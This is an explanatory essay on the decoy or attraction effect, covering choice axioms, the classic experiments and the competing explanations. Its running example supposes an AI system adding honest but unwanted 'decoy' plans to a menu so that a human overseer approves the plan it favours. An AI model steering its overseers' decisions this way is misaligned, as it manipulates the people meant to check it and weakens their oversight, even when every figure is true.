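# Decoy options and the disputed attraction effect

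## What is a decoy option, and why should adding one not matter?

A decoy option is clearly worse than one alternative on a menu but not clearly worse than another. Many experiments suggest that adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose the alternative that beats it, even when almost nobody picks the decoy. Psychologists and marketing researchers call this the attraction effect, the decoy effect, or the asymmetric dominance effect. It conflicts with the standard mathematical models of choice, in which adding a useless option cannot make an existing option more popular. It would also matter to anyone choosing from a list that someone else drew up, such as a shopper, a voter, or a person who must approve one of several plans that an AI system has proposed.

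### Two plans and a third

Suppose an AI system proposes two plans for the same job, and an overseer (a person or system) has to approve one. Plan A works 95% of the time and costs $90,000. Plan B works 85% of the time and costs $60,000. Neither is better outright, since A is more reliable but B is cheaper. An overseer who thinks ten extra percentage points of reliability are worth about $30,000 will have no clear preference between them, which is called near-indifference.

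Now the system adds a third plan, A′, which works 93% of the time and costs $95,000. A is more reliable (95%) and cheaper ($90,000), so it is a better choice than A′ whatever weight the overseer gives to reliability and cost. A′ is eight percentage points more reliable than B but costs $35,000 more, so an overseer who cared only about reliability would choose A′ over B.

One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every listed attribute and better on at least one. A dominates A′, but B does not. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) named this relation asymmetric dominance in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. In their vocabulary, which is still used, A is the target, B is the competitor, and A′ is the decoy, which is meant to help the target. The core set contains only the target and the competitor.

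These roles depend on which plan the system adds. If it had added a plan B′ that works 83% of the time and costs $65,000, B would be the target, because B beats B′ on both figures while A costs more than B′. Similarly, any plan that costs $90,000 or more and works more than 85% but no more than 95% of the time could serve as a decoy for A, except an exact copy of A. If the decoy's reliability fell to 80%, B would dominate it too, and the asymmetry would disappear.

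Every figure on this menu can be true. A′ can be a real plan with honest cost estimates, which the system would carry out if the overseer approved it. If adding A′ leads the overseer to choose A instead of B, someone checking the list line by line would still find no lie to correct. Here, "padding" means adding options in order to change the choice among the others, not so that anyone will pick them.

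The definition of dominance above goes attribute by attribute. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, prefer a definition in terms of whole options. In a straight contest the decoy should nearly always lose to the target, but should run the competitor about even. With T, C and D for target, competitor and decoy, and P(T | {T, D}) for the probability of choosing T when D is the only other option, they require

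P(T | {T, D}) ≫ 0.5 and P(C | {C, D}) ≈ 0.5.

The two definitions can disagree. Suppose the overseer values each percentage point of reliability at $3,000 and calculates what each option is worth after costs. A and B are each worth $195,000, and A′ is worth $184,000. A′ is now $11,000 worse than both, so the asymmetry is gone, although no figure on the menu has changed. Rath and colleagues make the same point with rectangles. A rectangle 10 units wide and 4 high is no better than a 10 by 5 rectangle on either side, and it is wider than a 5 by 10 one. But anyone who judges by area will find it smaller than both.

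### Why the third plan should not matter

Adding A′ should not change which plan an overseer with a fixed ranking chooses. The overseer still ranks A and B in the same order, and both are still available. A′ is never the best plan available because it comes below A in every sensible ranking.

Real people choose less consistently than that. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews an experiment in which 53 people made the same hundred choices between gambles in each of five sessions. Only one person made identical choices in all of the last three sessions. Theorists therefore work with probabilities, and ask how the probability of choosing an option may change when other options are added.

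Their weakest demand is regularity: adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing any option already there. For any option x on a smaller menu Y, and any larger menu X that contains everything in Y,

p(x | Y) ≥ p(x | X).

In the example, regularity requires that the probability of choosing A from A, B and A′ not exceed the probability of choosing it from A and B alone. This holds in random utility models, a wide class of theories in which a chooser's valuations fluctuate and the chooser takes whatever seems best at the moment. A is chosen from the larger menu only when it seems better than both B and A′. At every such moment it also seems better than B, so it must be chosen from the smaller menu at least as often. *The attraction effect and its explanations* (Castillo, 2019) describes regularity as the weakest consistency requirement in the theory of probabilistic choice. The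 argument assumes that the valuations of A and B fluctuate in the same way whether or not A′ is on the menu, a premise that matters a great deal later.

A stronger principle, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, concerns the ratio between two options. It requires that the odds of A against B stay the same whatever else is on the menu:

p(A | {A, B}) / p(B | {A, B}) = p(A | {A, B, A′}) / p(B | {A, B, A′}).

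Regularity can hold while independence fails. In the usual example, a traveller goes to work by car or blue bus, with a 50% probability of each. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. This gives the traveller no reason to drive less often, so the car stays at 50% and the buses get 25% each. Neither original option has become more likely to be chosen, so regularity holds. But the odds of car against blue bus have gone from 1:1 to 2:1. Independence therefore fails, and it fails reasonably, because the red bus is a substitute only for the blue one.

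(The literature can confuse here. Rieskamp and colleagues write that independence and regularity have no logical connection, but they mean a weaker form of independence, which concerns only the order of two probabilities. In the ratio form above, independence implies regularity.)

The best-known rule that satisfies both principles comes from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. Each option a has a fixed positive weight v(a), and its probability is its share of the total weight on the menu M:

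p(a | M) = v(a) / Σ v(b), with the sum running over every option b in M.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that taking logarithms of the weights turns the Luce choice rule into the multinomial logit model of economics, which neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists call the softmax function. If A and B each have a weight of 1, each plan has a probability of one half. Adding A′ with a weight of 0.04 raises the total to 2.04, so A and B get 1/2.04 each, or 49%, and A′ gets 0.04/2.04, or 2%. A′ takes its share from A and B in proportion to their weights, so both should lose slightly.

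In the attraction effect, by contrast, the target's share goes up. The table compares this pattern with some alternatives. The shares in all rows after the first two are invented.

| Menu | A | B | A′ | Odds of A to B | Regularity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 50% | 50% | – | 1.00 | – | – |
| A′ added, Luce's rule | 49% | 49% | 2% | 1.00 | holds | holds |
| A′ added, its share all from B | 50% | 48% | 2% | 1.04 | holds | fails |
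| A′ added, attraction effect | 56% | 42% | 2% | 1.33 | fails | fails |
| A′ added, repulsion effect | 42% | 56% | 2% | 0.75 | fails | fails |

In the repulsion effect, the decoy instead lowers the target's share and raises the share of the competitor, B. This also violates regularity, because adding another plan has increased B's share.

The third row shows how a common measure can mislead. Researchers often report the relative target share, which is the number of people choosing the target divided by the number choosing either the target or the competitor. In the third row it rises from 50% to 51%, although A gains no choosers. Castillo distinguishes two findings that are both called the attraction effect. One is a rise in A's share when A′ joins the core set, which violates regularity. The other is that each core option gets a larger share in a three-option menu with its own decoy than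 in one with the other option's decoy. This is a milder inconsistency, since it could occur with A at 49% beside A′ and 47% beside B′, both below its original 50%.

A breach of Luce's rule is not very troubling, because the rule fits A′ poorly even before any experiment begins. A weight of 0.04 implies that fewer than 4% of people would choose A′ over B. Yet half of them would choose A over B, and A′ is nearly as reliable as A for $5,000 more, so presumably a good many would choose A′ over B. No single weight for A′ fits both its comparison with A and its comparison with B. Huber and colleagues describe the problem as one of distance on a scale. A′ has to be infinitely far below A, because nobody should ever choose it over A, but only a finite distance below B, even though A and B are close together. Luce had avoided the problem by leaving dominated options out of the menus his theory covered.

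Regularity, however, holds in the bus example, and in 1977 Luce considered it the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disconfirmed. Huber and colleagues suggest this was because earlier tests had not included options dominated by one alternative but not by another.

Regularity has reasonable exceptions. Huber and colleagues take one from earlier work, in which a diner refuses to order the most expensive dish. If a more expensive dish is added to the menu, the diner can order the one that used to be the most expensive. An overseer with a policy of never approving the costliest plan would be in the same position. With only A and B to choose from, the overseer has to approve B, but adding A′ at $95,000 makes A eligible. The choice depends on the rest of the list by design, and whoever writes the list can exploit the policy by adding one option. Huber and colleagues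 set such cases aside in their 1982 paper because the effect they reported did not seem to need a rule of this kind.

Theorists are still working out what kind of chooser could show the effect. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, compare two rules for a chooser who pays more attention to some attributes than to others. Under the first rule, an option gets credit only for the attributes on which it ranks first. This rule obeys regularity and cannot produce the attraction effect unless the set of relevant attributes changes with the menu. Under the second, an option gets credit for its full rank on each attribute, and the effect can occur even when the attributes stay fixed. This is possible because adding A′ to the two plans moves B from second to third on reliability, while A stays first on reliability and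 second on cost.

### Compromise, phantom and similarity effects

Other additions to a menu also shift choices, and small changes to A′ are enough to turn it into one of them.

The compromise effect comes from adding an extreme option that turns one of the existing options into the middle one. Suppose the third plan works 99% of the time and costs $150,000. Neither A nor B dominates it, because it is the most reliable of the three, but A now looks like a compromise between the other two. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that the middle option would become more popular relative to its original rival, and his experiments supported this prediction.

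A phantom decoy is an attractive option that turns out to be unavailable. Hedgcock, Rao and Chen (2009), in *Could Ralph Nader's Entrance and Exit Have Helped Al Gore?*, give examples including sold-out hotel rooms and announced software that never ships. Phantom decoys can shift choices substantially. In a paperclip experiment described in *Deviations of rational choice*, about half the participants chose the target when offered only two options, and about four fifths chose it after a superior paperclip of a similar type had proved unavailable.

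The similarity effect works in the opposite direction, with a new option drawing people mostly away from the option it resembles. If the price of A′ falls from $95,000 to $85,000, A′ is no longer a decoy, because it is now slightly cheaper than A as well as slightly less reliable. People who care most about reliability will divide between A and A′, while those who prefer B will still choose it. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* gives the example of a job candidate who loses votes to a near-copy while the rival with the opposite strengths is mostly unaffected. Before 1982, marketing managers expected any new product to have this effect, so they tried to make new products unlike the ones they already sold. The attraction effect would mean that adding a similar option can instead help an existing one, provided the new option is clearly worse.

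An option can also be nearly dominated, such as a plan that works 95.5% of the time and costs $120,000. Rieskamp and colleagues and *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* use "attraction effect" only for such cases. Rath and colleagues, like many others, use it for full asymmetric dominance, which is now the more common usage.

It is an open question whether the effect is real outside stylised tests. The 1982 experiments found it among business students who saw two figures for each option, and *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found a similar bias in British wine purchases. Other researchers have mostly failed to find it with photographs, tastes and other realistic materials. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An experimenter usually adds one decoy, in a position fixed beforehand, but an author who wants the overseer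 to pick A can choose how many plans to add and where to put them. The effect could then be larger than in the experiments, or there could still be none.

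## What did the early experiments find, and how is the effect measured?

Huber and colleagues designed their 1982 experiment to break regularity. They asked 153 business students to make hypothetical choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, with each option described only by two figures. In one beer problem, the target cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality score of 50 out of 100, the competitor cost $2.60 and scored 70, and the decoy cost $1.80 and scored 40.

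Different groups saw the decoy in different places, so each core option was the target for some students and the competitor for others. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the target had a larger share with a decoy than without one. The average gain was 9.2 percentage points, although only about 2% of choices went to the decoy.

| Product | Figures given | Core shares without a decoy | Average gain for the target | Decoys that helped |
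|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television sets | distortion, reliability | 75% / 25% | 16.0 points | 4 of 4 |
| Cars | ride quality, fuel economy | 44% / 56% | 13.0 points | 4 of 4 |
| Restaurants | driving time, food quality | 30% / 70% | 10.5 points | 3 of 4 |
| Beer | price, quality | 43% / 57% | 10.0 points | 3 of 4 |
| Film | developing time, colour | 24% / 76% | 3.8 points | 2 of 4 |
| Lotteries | chance of winning, prize | 75% / 25% | 2.0 points | 2 of 4 |

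The decoy's position also mattered. Decoys that were worse than the target only on the target's weaker attribute, as in the beer problem, added 13 points on average. Those that were worse only on the target's stronger attribute added 4 points, and those that were worse on both added 8.

Some of these choice sets clearly worked and others did not. One decoy lifted a television set from 25% of choices to 62%, while another, meant to help a restaurant, cut its share from 30% to 21%. In 2014 the same three researchers wrote that a decoy will have little effect on people who already have a clear preference between the target and the competitor, in a passage that Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016), in *A monetary measure of the strength and robustness of the attraction effect*, quote. The 1982 figures fit this only in part. Film and lotteries had lopsided splits and the smallest gains, but television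 sets had an equally lopsided split and the largest gain. (A split of 75 to 25 doesn't reveal how strongly each student felt, so the television sets do not refute the idea either.)

Huber and colleagues also looked for the effect within individuals. Two weeks after the first session, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it, a much smaller difference. In 109 cases a student switched between the target and the competitor. In 69 of these, the student chose the target when the decoy was present, and in the other 40, the competitor. In another eight cases, the student chose the target when the decoy was absent but chose the decoy when it was present. If these count against the effect, the split is 69 to 48, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers attributed the weak result to many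 students repeating their choices from two weeks before.

This problem may affect the 9.2-point figure. Of the 153 students, about 150 were in the decoy groups for each product and about 102 were in the two-option baseline. Nearly everyone in the baseline must therefore also have answered a version with a decoy. But the baseline pools students who had seen decoys on opposite sides, so their habits from the first session would partly cancel out.

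### Pens, microwave ovens and magazine subscriptions

It is hard to have feelings about a beer described only by a price and a score, and some critics suspected that the effect would shrink once people could judge the products properly. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) therefore used catalogue photographs, real product descriptions and samples that people could handle.

In their pen study, students could keep $6 or trade it for an elegant Cross pen, and 36% of 106 students chose the pen. Another 115 students had the same choice plus a second pen, which the researchers had picked because it was unattractive. Only 2% chose the unattractive pen, but 46% chose the Cross pen. The choices had consequences because one participant in ten received what they had chosen. The result is statistically weak (t = 1.5, p < 0.10), and a ten-point gap between groups of this size could easily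 be chance. Other researchers have since tried to repeat this study and the subscription example below.

The microwave study gave a larger shift. When 60 students chose between a small Emerson oven and a mid-sized Panasonic, both at 35% off, 43% took the Panasonic. When another 60 could also choose a larger Panasonic at only 10% off, 60% took the mid-sized one and 13% took the larger one. The larger oven was a visibly worse deal, though not strictly dominated. All the students had studied all three ovens beforehand, so adding the larger Panasonic to the choices gave them no new information about what was on the market.

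The most famous example comes from a subscription page of *The Economist*. It offered web access for $59, the printed magazine for $125, and both together for $125. The print-only offer is a decoy for the combined one, which costs the same and includes more. In *Predictably Irrational*, Ariely describes presenting the three offers to 100 students at MIT's business school. Sixteen chose web access, 84 chose the combination and nobody chose print alone. When he removed the print-only offer, the combination's share was 32%, according to A Learning Day's *On Decoys and High Price Entrees* (2012), a blog post about the book.

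Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan (2004), in *Extending Compromise Effect Models to Complex Buying Situations and Other Context Effects*, report the same test with their own MBA students. The share choosing the combination rose from 43% (13 of 30) without the decoy to 72% (21 of 29) with it, a gain of 29 points compared with Ariely's 52. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 5 to 53 points, so the two results are compatible, but neither is a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

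The subscription example also has a weakness that the microwave study doesn't. Readers learn only from the print-only offer that print by itself costs $125 and that web access comes free with the combination. Someone who changes their mind after learning this may be responding sensibly to the prices.

*Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* (Heath and Chatterjee, 1995) pooled the existing experiments in a meta-analysis. Choices violated independence of irrelevant alternatives throughout, but they violated regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand. Decoys increased the share of higher-quality brands but typically not that of lower-quality ones, and they took more share from lower-quality competitors than from higher-quality ones. In both the microwave and subscription examples, the target is the better and more expensive product, which is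 the case where the effect is strongest.

In the example of the two plans, this pattern would mean that A′ increases approvals of the reliable plan A, while B′ does little for the cheap plan B. But Heath and Chatterjee also ran a large experiment on two populations. The kind of people researchers usually recruit showed the same pattern as the meta-analysis, and the less traditional group showed the reverse. So an author who wanted to bias a menu would need to know something about its readers.

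### Raw and relative shares

The results for the lower-quality brands violated independence but not regularity. Whether an experiment with that result counts as a success depends on which share the researcher reports.

Suppose 100 overseers split 50 to 50 between plans A and B. Another 100 also see A′, and 49 choose A, 41 choose B and 10 choose A′. A's raw share has fallen by one point, and B's has fallen too, so regularity holds. But A's relative target share, which leaves out the ten who chose A′, has gone up:

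49 / (49 + 41) = 54%.

Under Luce's rule, A′ would have taken five choosers from each plan, leaving each with 45 and a relative share of 50%, but A lost only one. Independence therefore fails in the direction the attraction effect predicts, even though adding A′ did not increase the number of people choosing A. The raw share tests regularity, and the relative share tests independence. Independence is the stricter condition, so a violation that appears only in relative shares is less surprising than one that appears in raw shares.

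According to Huber and colleagues, an added option takes choices away from the existing ones, which they call substitution, and may also tilt the remaining choices towards one of them, which they call distortion. In the example, substitution takes ten choices from the two plans and hides the distortion. They think substitution may also have hidden distortion in earlier experiments, where the added options were good enough to take a substantial share. When only 2% of people choose the decoy, the raw and relative shares of the other options are nearly the same. The decoy's own share may also affect the size of the effect. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, studied beer, cars and television sets and included the decoy's share among seven variables that together explained the effect to a considerable extent.

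In a second classroom test by Kivetz and colleagues, an option's relative share rose, but its raw share may not have. The test used three Xerox office machines, the Pro 35 at $10,000, the Pro 45 at $12,800 and the Pro 55 at $17,500. The Pro 55 offered little more than the Pro 45 except ten extra pages a minute. Without the Pro 55, 22 of 31 students (71%) preferred the Pro 45 to the Pro 35. With it, the Pro 45's relative share was 89%, or 25 of the 28 students who chose either of the two cheaper machines. If eight other students chose the Pro 55, the Pro 45's raw share was 25 of 36, or 69%, no higher than before.

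The rise in relative share also would not prove that any student was inconsistent. A student who wanted either the fastest machine or the cheapest would choose the Pro 35 from the short menu and the Pro 55 from the long one. That switch raises the relative share of the Pro 45, which the student never wanted. Simonson and Tversky point out more generally that differences in taste can shift relative shares even when everyone has a fixed ranking. The problem is smaller with a strictly dominated decoy, because nobody with a fixed ranking should choose one except by mistake.

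Many recent experiments report only the relative target share, averaged over trials in which each core option takes its turn as the target. *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice* (Spektor, Kellen and Klauer, 2022) counts an average above one half as attraction and an average below it as repulsion. One half is the right benchmark because the options take turns as the target. Suppose overseers like reliability, so that 70% of the choices between A and B go to A whatever the decoy. The relative target share is then 70% when A is the target and 30% when B is, which averages to 50%. If each decoy instead adds four percentage points to its target's share, the shares are 74% and 34%, and the average is 54%. In an experiment where A is always the target, a 70% share could simply reflect a liking for A, so the researcher needs a comparison group that chooses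 between A and B without a decoy.

### Adding a decoy or swapping it

Most of the experiments described so far compare a menu of two options with a menu of three. In another common design, everyone sees three options, and the decoy is paired with one core option for half the people and with the other for the rest. Simonson and Tversky did this with paper towels and facial tissues, and found that more students chose each good product when the menu included its own decoy. When the menu included a poor paper towel, 63% chose the good towel and 28% the good tissues. When it included poor tissues instead, the figures were 52% and 42%.

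Swapping keeps both menus the same length, so the mere presence of a third option cannot explain the difference. But it provides no baseline. The good towel did 11 points better with the poor towel than with the poor tissues, which may have happened because the poor towel helped it, the poor tissues hurt it, or both.

Adding a decoy is a test of regularity. Swapping decoys, as Castillo explains, is a test of a stronger condition, the weak axiom of stochastic revealed preference. This axiom limits how much an option x can gain when menu Y replaces menu X:

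p(x | Y) − p(x | X) ≤ the total share, on X, of the options that are missing from Y.

When the poor towel replaced the poor tissues, the good towel gained 11 points. The poor tissues had held only 7%, so the gain broke the axiom, which limits it to the share held by the removed options. If nobody ever picks the decoys, any gain breaks the axiom. Regularity is the special case in which Y contains everything on X and more. Nothing is removed, so the limit is zero and the axiom allows x no gain. Every violation of regularity therefore violates the axiom, but the axiom can also fail in other ways.

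A swap can still provide indirect evidence about regularity. If regularity held for both good products, then on a menu of just those two, the towel would need at least 63% of choices and the tissues at least 42%. Those shares add up to an impossible 105%, so regularity must fail for at least one of them. But this takes the percentages at face value, and with just over a hundred students in each group, chance could easily produce a five-point excess.

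Castillo ran both comparisons in one experiment and paid participants according to their choices. The options were gambles that offered some chance of a cash prize and otherwise nothing. Both forms of the effect appeared, and violations of the stronger axiom were more common, as the logic predicts. The effect was roughly half as large as in earlier reports.

### Putting a price on the effect

The share of people choosing each option shows how many decisions a decoy changed, but not how much the choosers lost as a result. Someone who is nearly indifferent between A and B loses almost nothing by switching from B to A. Crosetto and Gaudeul wanted to know how much worse the target could become before people stopped favouring it.

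Researchers gave 202 students in Jena, Germany, money to buy imaginary paint for a fixed area, and let them keep whatever they had left from one randomly drawn task. In each of 18 tasks, a student saw three kinds of bucket, each with a price and a grey shape showing how much area it would cover. The decoy had the same shape and size as the target but a higher price. One offer was the cheapest per square metre, but students could not easily tell which by eye. Across the tasks, the target ranged from a much better deal than the competitor to a much worse one.

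Crosetto and Gaudeul then fitted a curve relating the probability P of choosing the target to its premium, meaning its percentage advantage in value over the competitor:

ln [P / (1 − P)] = β + γ × premium.

If decoys do not affect a student, β is zero and P is 50% when the two offers are equally good. The average estimates were β = 0.164 and γ = 0.020. Setting the premium to zero gives P = 54%, a share of choices, which is the usual kind of measure. Setting P to 50% gives a premium of −β/γ, or about −8%, which means the students chose the target at least half the time until it was about 8% more expensive than the competitor. On average, this preference cost them about 90 cents out of €11.40.

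Whether decoy choices are counted also makes a large difference here. The students chose the decoy 5.8% of the time. Leaving those choices out raises the share from 54% to 58%, but nearly doubles the monetary measure, from 8% to 15%.

How much worse the target can be before people stop favoring it also depends on how precisely they can compare the offers, because γ, the steepness of the curve, is in the denominator. If γ were twice as large and β the same, the students would still choose the target 54% of the time at equal value, but they would stop favoring it once it was 4% worse. The 8% figure therefore applies to people judging areas by eye. An overseer reading about plans A and B can compare $90,000 with $60,000 exactly, but may have only a vague idea of what ten points of reliability are worth. That vagueness would determine how bad a deal A could become before the decoy stopped working.

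## Why might an inferior option make a similar one more attractive?

Suppose a traveller is booking a weekend in a city. Hotel A has an excellent location and costs £140 a night, and hotel B is further out and costs £100. The traveller can't decide whether the better location is worth the extra £40. Then a third hotel, C, appears, slightly less central than A and priced at £165. Trendl (2019) introduces the attraction effect with this example in *Essays on context effects in behavioural economics*. A is the target, B is the competitor and C is the decoy.

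One way to organise the explanations is to imagine that the traveller gives each hotel a score:

score = (weight of location × value of this location) + (weight of price × value of this price) + any bonus.

In *Repulsion Effect*, Banerjee (2020) uses a classification from the psychologists Wedell and Pettibone, which groups explanations by the part of an option's score that the decoy changes. C might make location matter more (a weight change), make £140 seem less expensive (a value shift), or raise A's score because A beats C (added value). Other researchers doubt that people calculate a score at all, or think that the traveller learns something useful from C.

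### Stretching the range of prices

The range account explains the effect as a value shift. With only A and B available, prices run from £100 to £140, so the £40 gap between them is the whole range. Adding C widens the range to £65, and the £40 gap becomes only 62% of it. If people judge a gap by its share of the range, A's price disadvantage has shrunk by more than a third. A's location advantage hasn't shrunk, because C lies between A and B on location and so doesn't change that range. A traveller who was undecided before should now prefer A. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) give a sensory parallel, in which a tepid and a warm bucket of water feel more alike to someone who has just put a hand in a hot one.

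C also adds a new level of location between those of A and B. Huber and colleagues thought this might draw attention to location, or make A and B seem further apart because another level now lies between them. They therefore distinguished decoys by what they add to the set of options.

| Type of decoy | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Range | as central as A, £165 | a wider range on price, where A is weak |
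| Frequency | slightly less central than A, £140 | an extra level on location, where A is strong |
| Range-frequency | slightly less central than A, £165 (hotel C) | both |

If the range account is right, a more expensive decoy should work better. At £220, C would reduce the gap between A and B to a third of the range. Huber and colleagues tested this in 1982 with extreme range decoys, which added twice as much to the range as the ordinary ones. Both kinds helped the target about equally, so the researchers concluded that range alone could not explain the effect. But they used extreme decoys only for lotteries, film and television sets, and ordinary range decoys for all six products, so a difference between products could have hidden a difference between decoys.

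The other results from 1982 don't fit the range account well either. Range-frequency decoys ought to combine two advantages, but they helped the target less than range decoys did, and the small gain from frequency decoys was not statistically significant. Huber and colleagues suggested that people find it harder to notice that one option dominates another when they have to check both attributes. But if noticing matters, the effect depends on dominance as well as on the spread of the numbers. A hotel at £165 with a location as poor as B's would help distinguish the two explanations. It would stretch the price range exactly as C does, but B would dominate it too. The range account predicts it would still help A.

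### Making the exchange rate look good

Simonson and Tversky proposed that people judge a trade-off by comparing it with other trade-offs, which they called trade-off contrast. Frederick and colleagues illustrate it with three cars. The first does 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, the second does 35 and costs $35,000, and the third does 36 and costs $42,000. Moving from the first car to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon. Moving from the second to the third costs $7,000 for just one. Next to that, $1,000 looks like a bargain, so the second car becomes more attractive. (The second car doesn't strictly dominate the third, which is slightly more efficient.)

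In Simonson and Tversky's formal version, the rate a buyer is willing to pay is a mixture of the rate they had in mind beforehand and the average rate on the menu. Take a buyer who thinks an extra mile per gallon is worth $1,000 and so is undecided between the first two cars. The third car adds a rate of $7,000 in comparison with the second car and about $1,550 in comparison with the first. The average of the three rates is about $3,180. If the menu counts for a tenth of the buyer's judgement, the new rate is

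0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $3,180 ≈ $1,220.

At that rate, the third car is still a very bad deal, but the second car's ten extra miles per gallon are worth about $12,200 and cost only $10,000, so the previously undecided buyer now prefers the second car.

The hotel example is similar. Suppose A scores 9 out of 10 for location, C scores 8 and B scores 5. Moving from B to A costs £10 a point, and moving from B to C costs nearly £22. Simonson and Tversky regard dominance as an extreme case of trade-off contrast, but their average is hard to apply to it because there is no sensible exchange rate for paying £25 more to move from A to C, which has a worse location.

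If people pick up exchange rates from the options they see, rates they saw earlier should affect their choices even after those options are gone. Simonson and Tversky asked one group of students to choose between computers on which extra memory cost $4 a kilobyte, and another group to choose between computers on which it cost 50 cents. Both groups then chose between the same computers, on which it cost $2 a kilobyte. The first group chose the computer with more memory 52% of the time, compared with 18% for the second.

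That difference could be sensible, because the students may have learned what memory normally costs. So the researchers repeated the test with gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact discs, whose value to a student shouldn't depend on earlier offers. One randomly selected student received the gift they had chosen. Students first chose between gifts that traded a coupon against either $5 or $15 in cash, then between gifts that traded it against $10. In the later choice, those who had seen the $5 rate took the gift with more cash 73% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had seen the $15 rate.

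Students tended to choose the option furthest from the ones they had already seen. This also counts against the simpler idea that people who see several similar options infer that this kind of option is popular. If that were the main cause, students should have preferred the option most similar to the ones they had seen.

The range account is harder to exclude, because the earlier options also differed in how widely their attributes ranged. Simonson and Tversky rely on a 1983 experiment by Huber and Puto, in which changing the exchange rate shifted choices but stretching the range had no significant effect. One of Simonson and Tversky's own experiments doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because trade-off contrast and dividing each gap by its range both predict all four shifts it found. The experiment offered 87-octane petrol at $1.01 a gallon, 93-octane at $1.21, and 90-octane at either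 $1.08 (slightly good value) or $1.14 (slightly poor value). When all three grades were available instead of two, the 90-octane petrol's share relative to the 93-octane rose from 68% to 88% at the lower price and fell from 67% to 44% at the higher one. Its share relative to the 87-octane also rose at the lower price and fell at the higher one.

Both accounts seem to depend on numerical attributes. Frederick and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate an exchange rate between price and a photograph of a view, and it is unclear how diluted grape juice could widen the range between grape and cherry. On both accounts, the effect should therefore weaken or vanish when people see or taste the options instead of reading figures. Neither account easily explains why Simonson and Tversky found the effect with paper towels and facial tissues, which had no numerical attributes to compare.

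### Having something to say for the choice

In 1989, Simonson suggested that people who can't decide what they want choose the option they can best defend. The traveller can defend A by arguing that location matters most, or B by arguing that price does, and may find neither argument convincing. With C available, the traveller can also argue that A is both more central and cheaper than C. This argument doesn't work for B, which is cheaper than C but less central.

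The argument that A beats C would be especially useful to someone booking for a colleague. The colleague might disagree that location is worth £40, but can't dispute that A is better than C, because that doesn't depend on taste. It is still a poor argument for choosing A over B, since it only rules out C. But Simonson's explanation requires only that people trying to break a tie find it persuasive.

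Simonson therefore predicted that decoys would work better on people who expected to justify their choice to others whose preferences they didn't know, and his experiments supported this. He acknowledged that any explanation of the attraction effect was after the fact, because Huber and colleagues had already reported the effect. Partly for this reason, he also tested the compromise effect, which he predicted from the same idea.

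A competing explanation is that decoys save effort. Comparing A with C is easy and comparing either with B is hard, so a traveller who wants to avoid effort might compare only A and C and book the better one. Trendl describes a related proposal, that people find difficult trade-offs unpleasant and choose A to avoid one. If either idea is right, people who choose the target should find the decision easier. Simonson found that choices of the dominating brand were associated with more elaborate and more difficult decisions, which better fits the idea that people search for reasons. But this may be partly because people with no clear preference are likely to find the decision hard and are also easier for a decoy to sway.

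Researchers have reported decoy effects in honeybees, grey jays, rhesus macaques and even slime moulds. This challenges the justification account, because these organisms don't have to justify their choices to anyone. If the effects are real and have the same cause as the human one, reasons can't be essential to it. But the evidence is too inconsistent to settle this. According to Trendl, about as many animal studies report conflicting results, including a later one with macaques.

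### Comparing two hotels at a time

So far, the traveller has looked at all three hotels together. Huber and colleagues also considered a knockout, in which the traveller compares two hotels, drops the loser and compares the winner with the third. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, A always beats C, and C beats B 40% of the time.

- If the traveller starts with A and B, A wins overall 50% of the time.
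- If the traveller starts with A and C, A also wins 50% of the time.
- If the traveller starts with B and C, A wins 70% of the time, because C sometimes eliminates B and then always loses to A.

If each starting pair is equally likely, the traveller chooses A with a probability of about 57%, B with 37% and C with 7%. Adding C has raised A's probability from 50%, which violates regularity, even though the traveller has never misjudged a pair.

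Most recent theories use a more gradual version of this idea. In evidence-accumulation models, attention moves among the options and their attributes, and each comparison slightly raises or lowers the support for an option. The person chooses the first option whose total support reaches a threshold. The process is noisy, so the same person can choose differently on different days. Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, emphasise that in most of these models the person constructs a preference during the comparison instead of recalling an existing one.

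Decision by sampling is the easiest of these theories to work through by hand. The traveller repeatedly takes two hotels and one attribute, and the better hotel gets a point. Without C, A wins on location and B wins on price, so they have one point each. With C, there are six comparisons:

| Comparison | Winner on location | Winner on price |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| A and C | A | A |
| B and C | C | B |

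Adding C gives A two new wins and B only one. A now has three points, B has two and C has one, so A should usually reach the threshold first.

This simple count seems to be wrong about which decoys work best. In the 1982 experiments, range decoys had the largest effect, but the count predicts that they help A less than range-frequency decoys do. If C is a range decoy exactly as central as A, the two tie on location, so A loses a point and is level with B at two each. The same happens with a frequency decoy that costs exactly as much as A. If ties earn half a point each, A leads B, but only by half as much as with the range-frequency decoy. A fuller model can avoid the problem by making some comparisons more frequent than others, but then the explanation depends on those frequencies as well as the count of wins.

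Other models get the same result differently, as Trendl explains:

- In multialternative decision field theory, options inhibit one another, most strongly when they are similar. C does badly in comparisons, so its support becomes negative, and inhibition from a negative value gives its neighbour A a boost.
- In the leaky competing accumulator, inhibition works together with loss aversion, meaning that disadvantages count for more than advantages of the same size. B has a large disadvantage in location against both A and C, while A's only disadvantage is its price against B.
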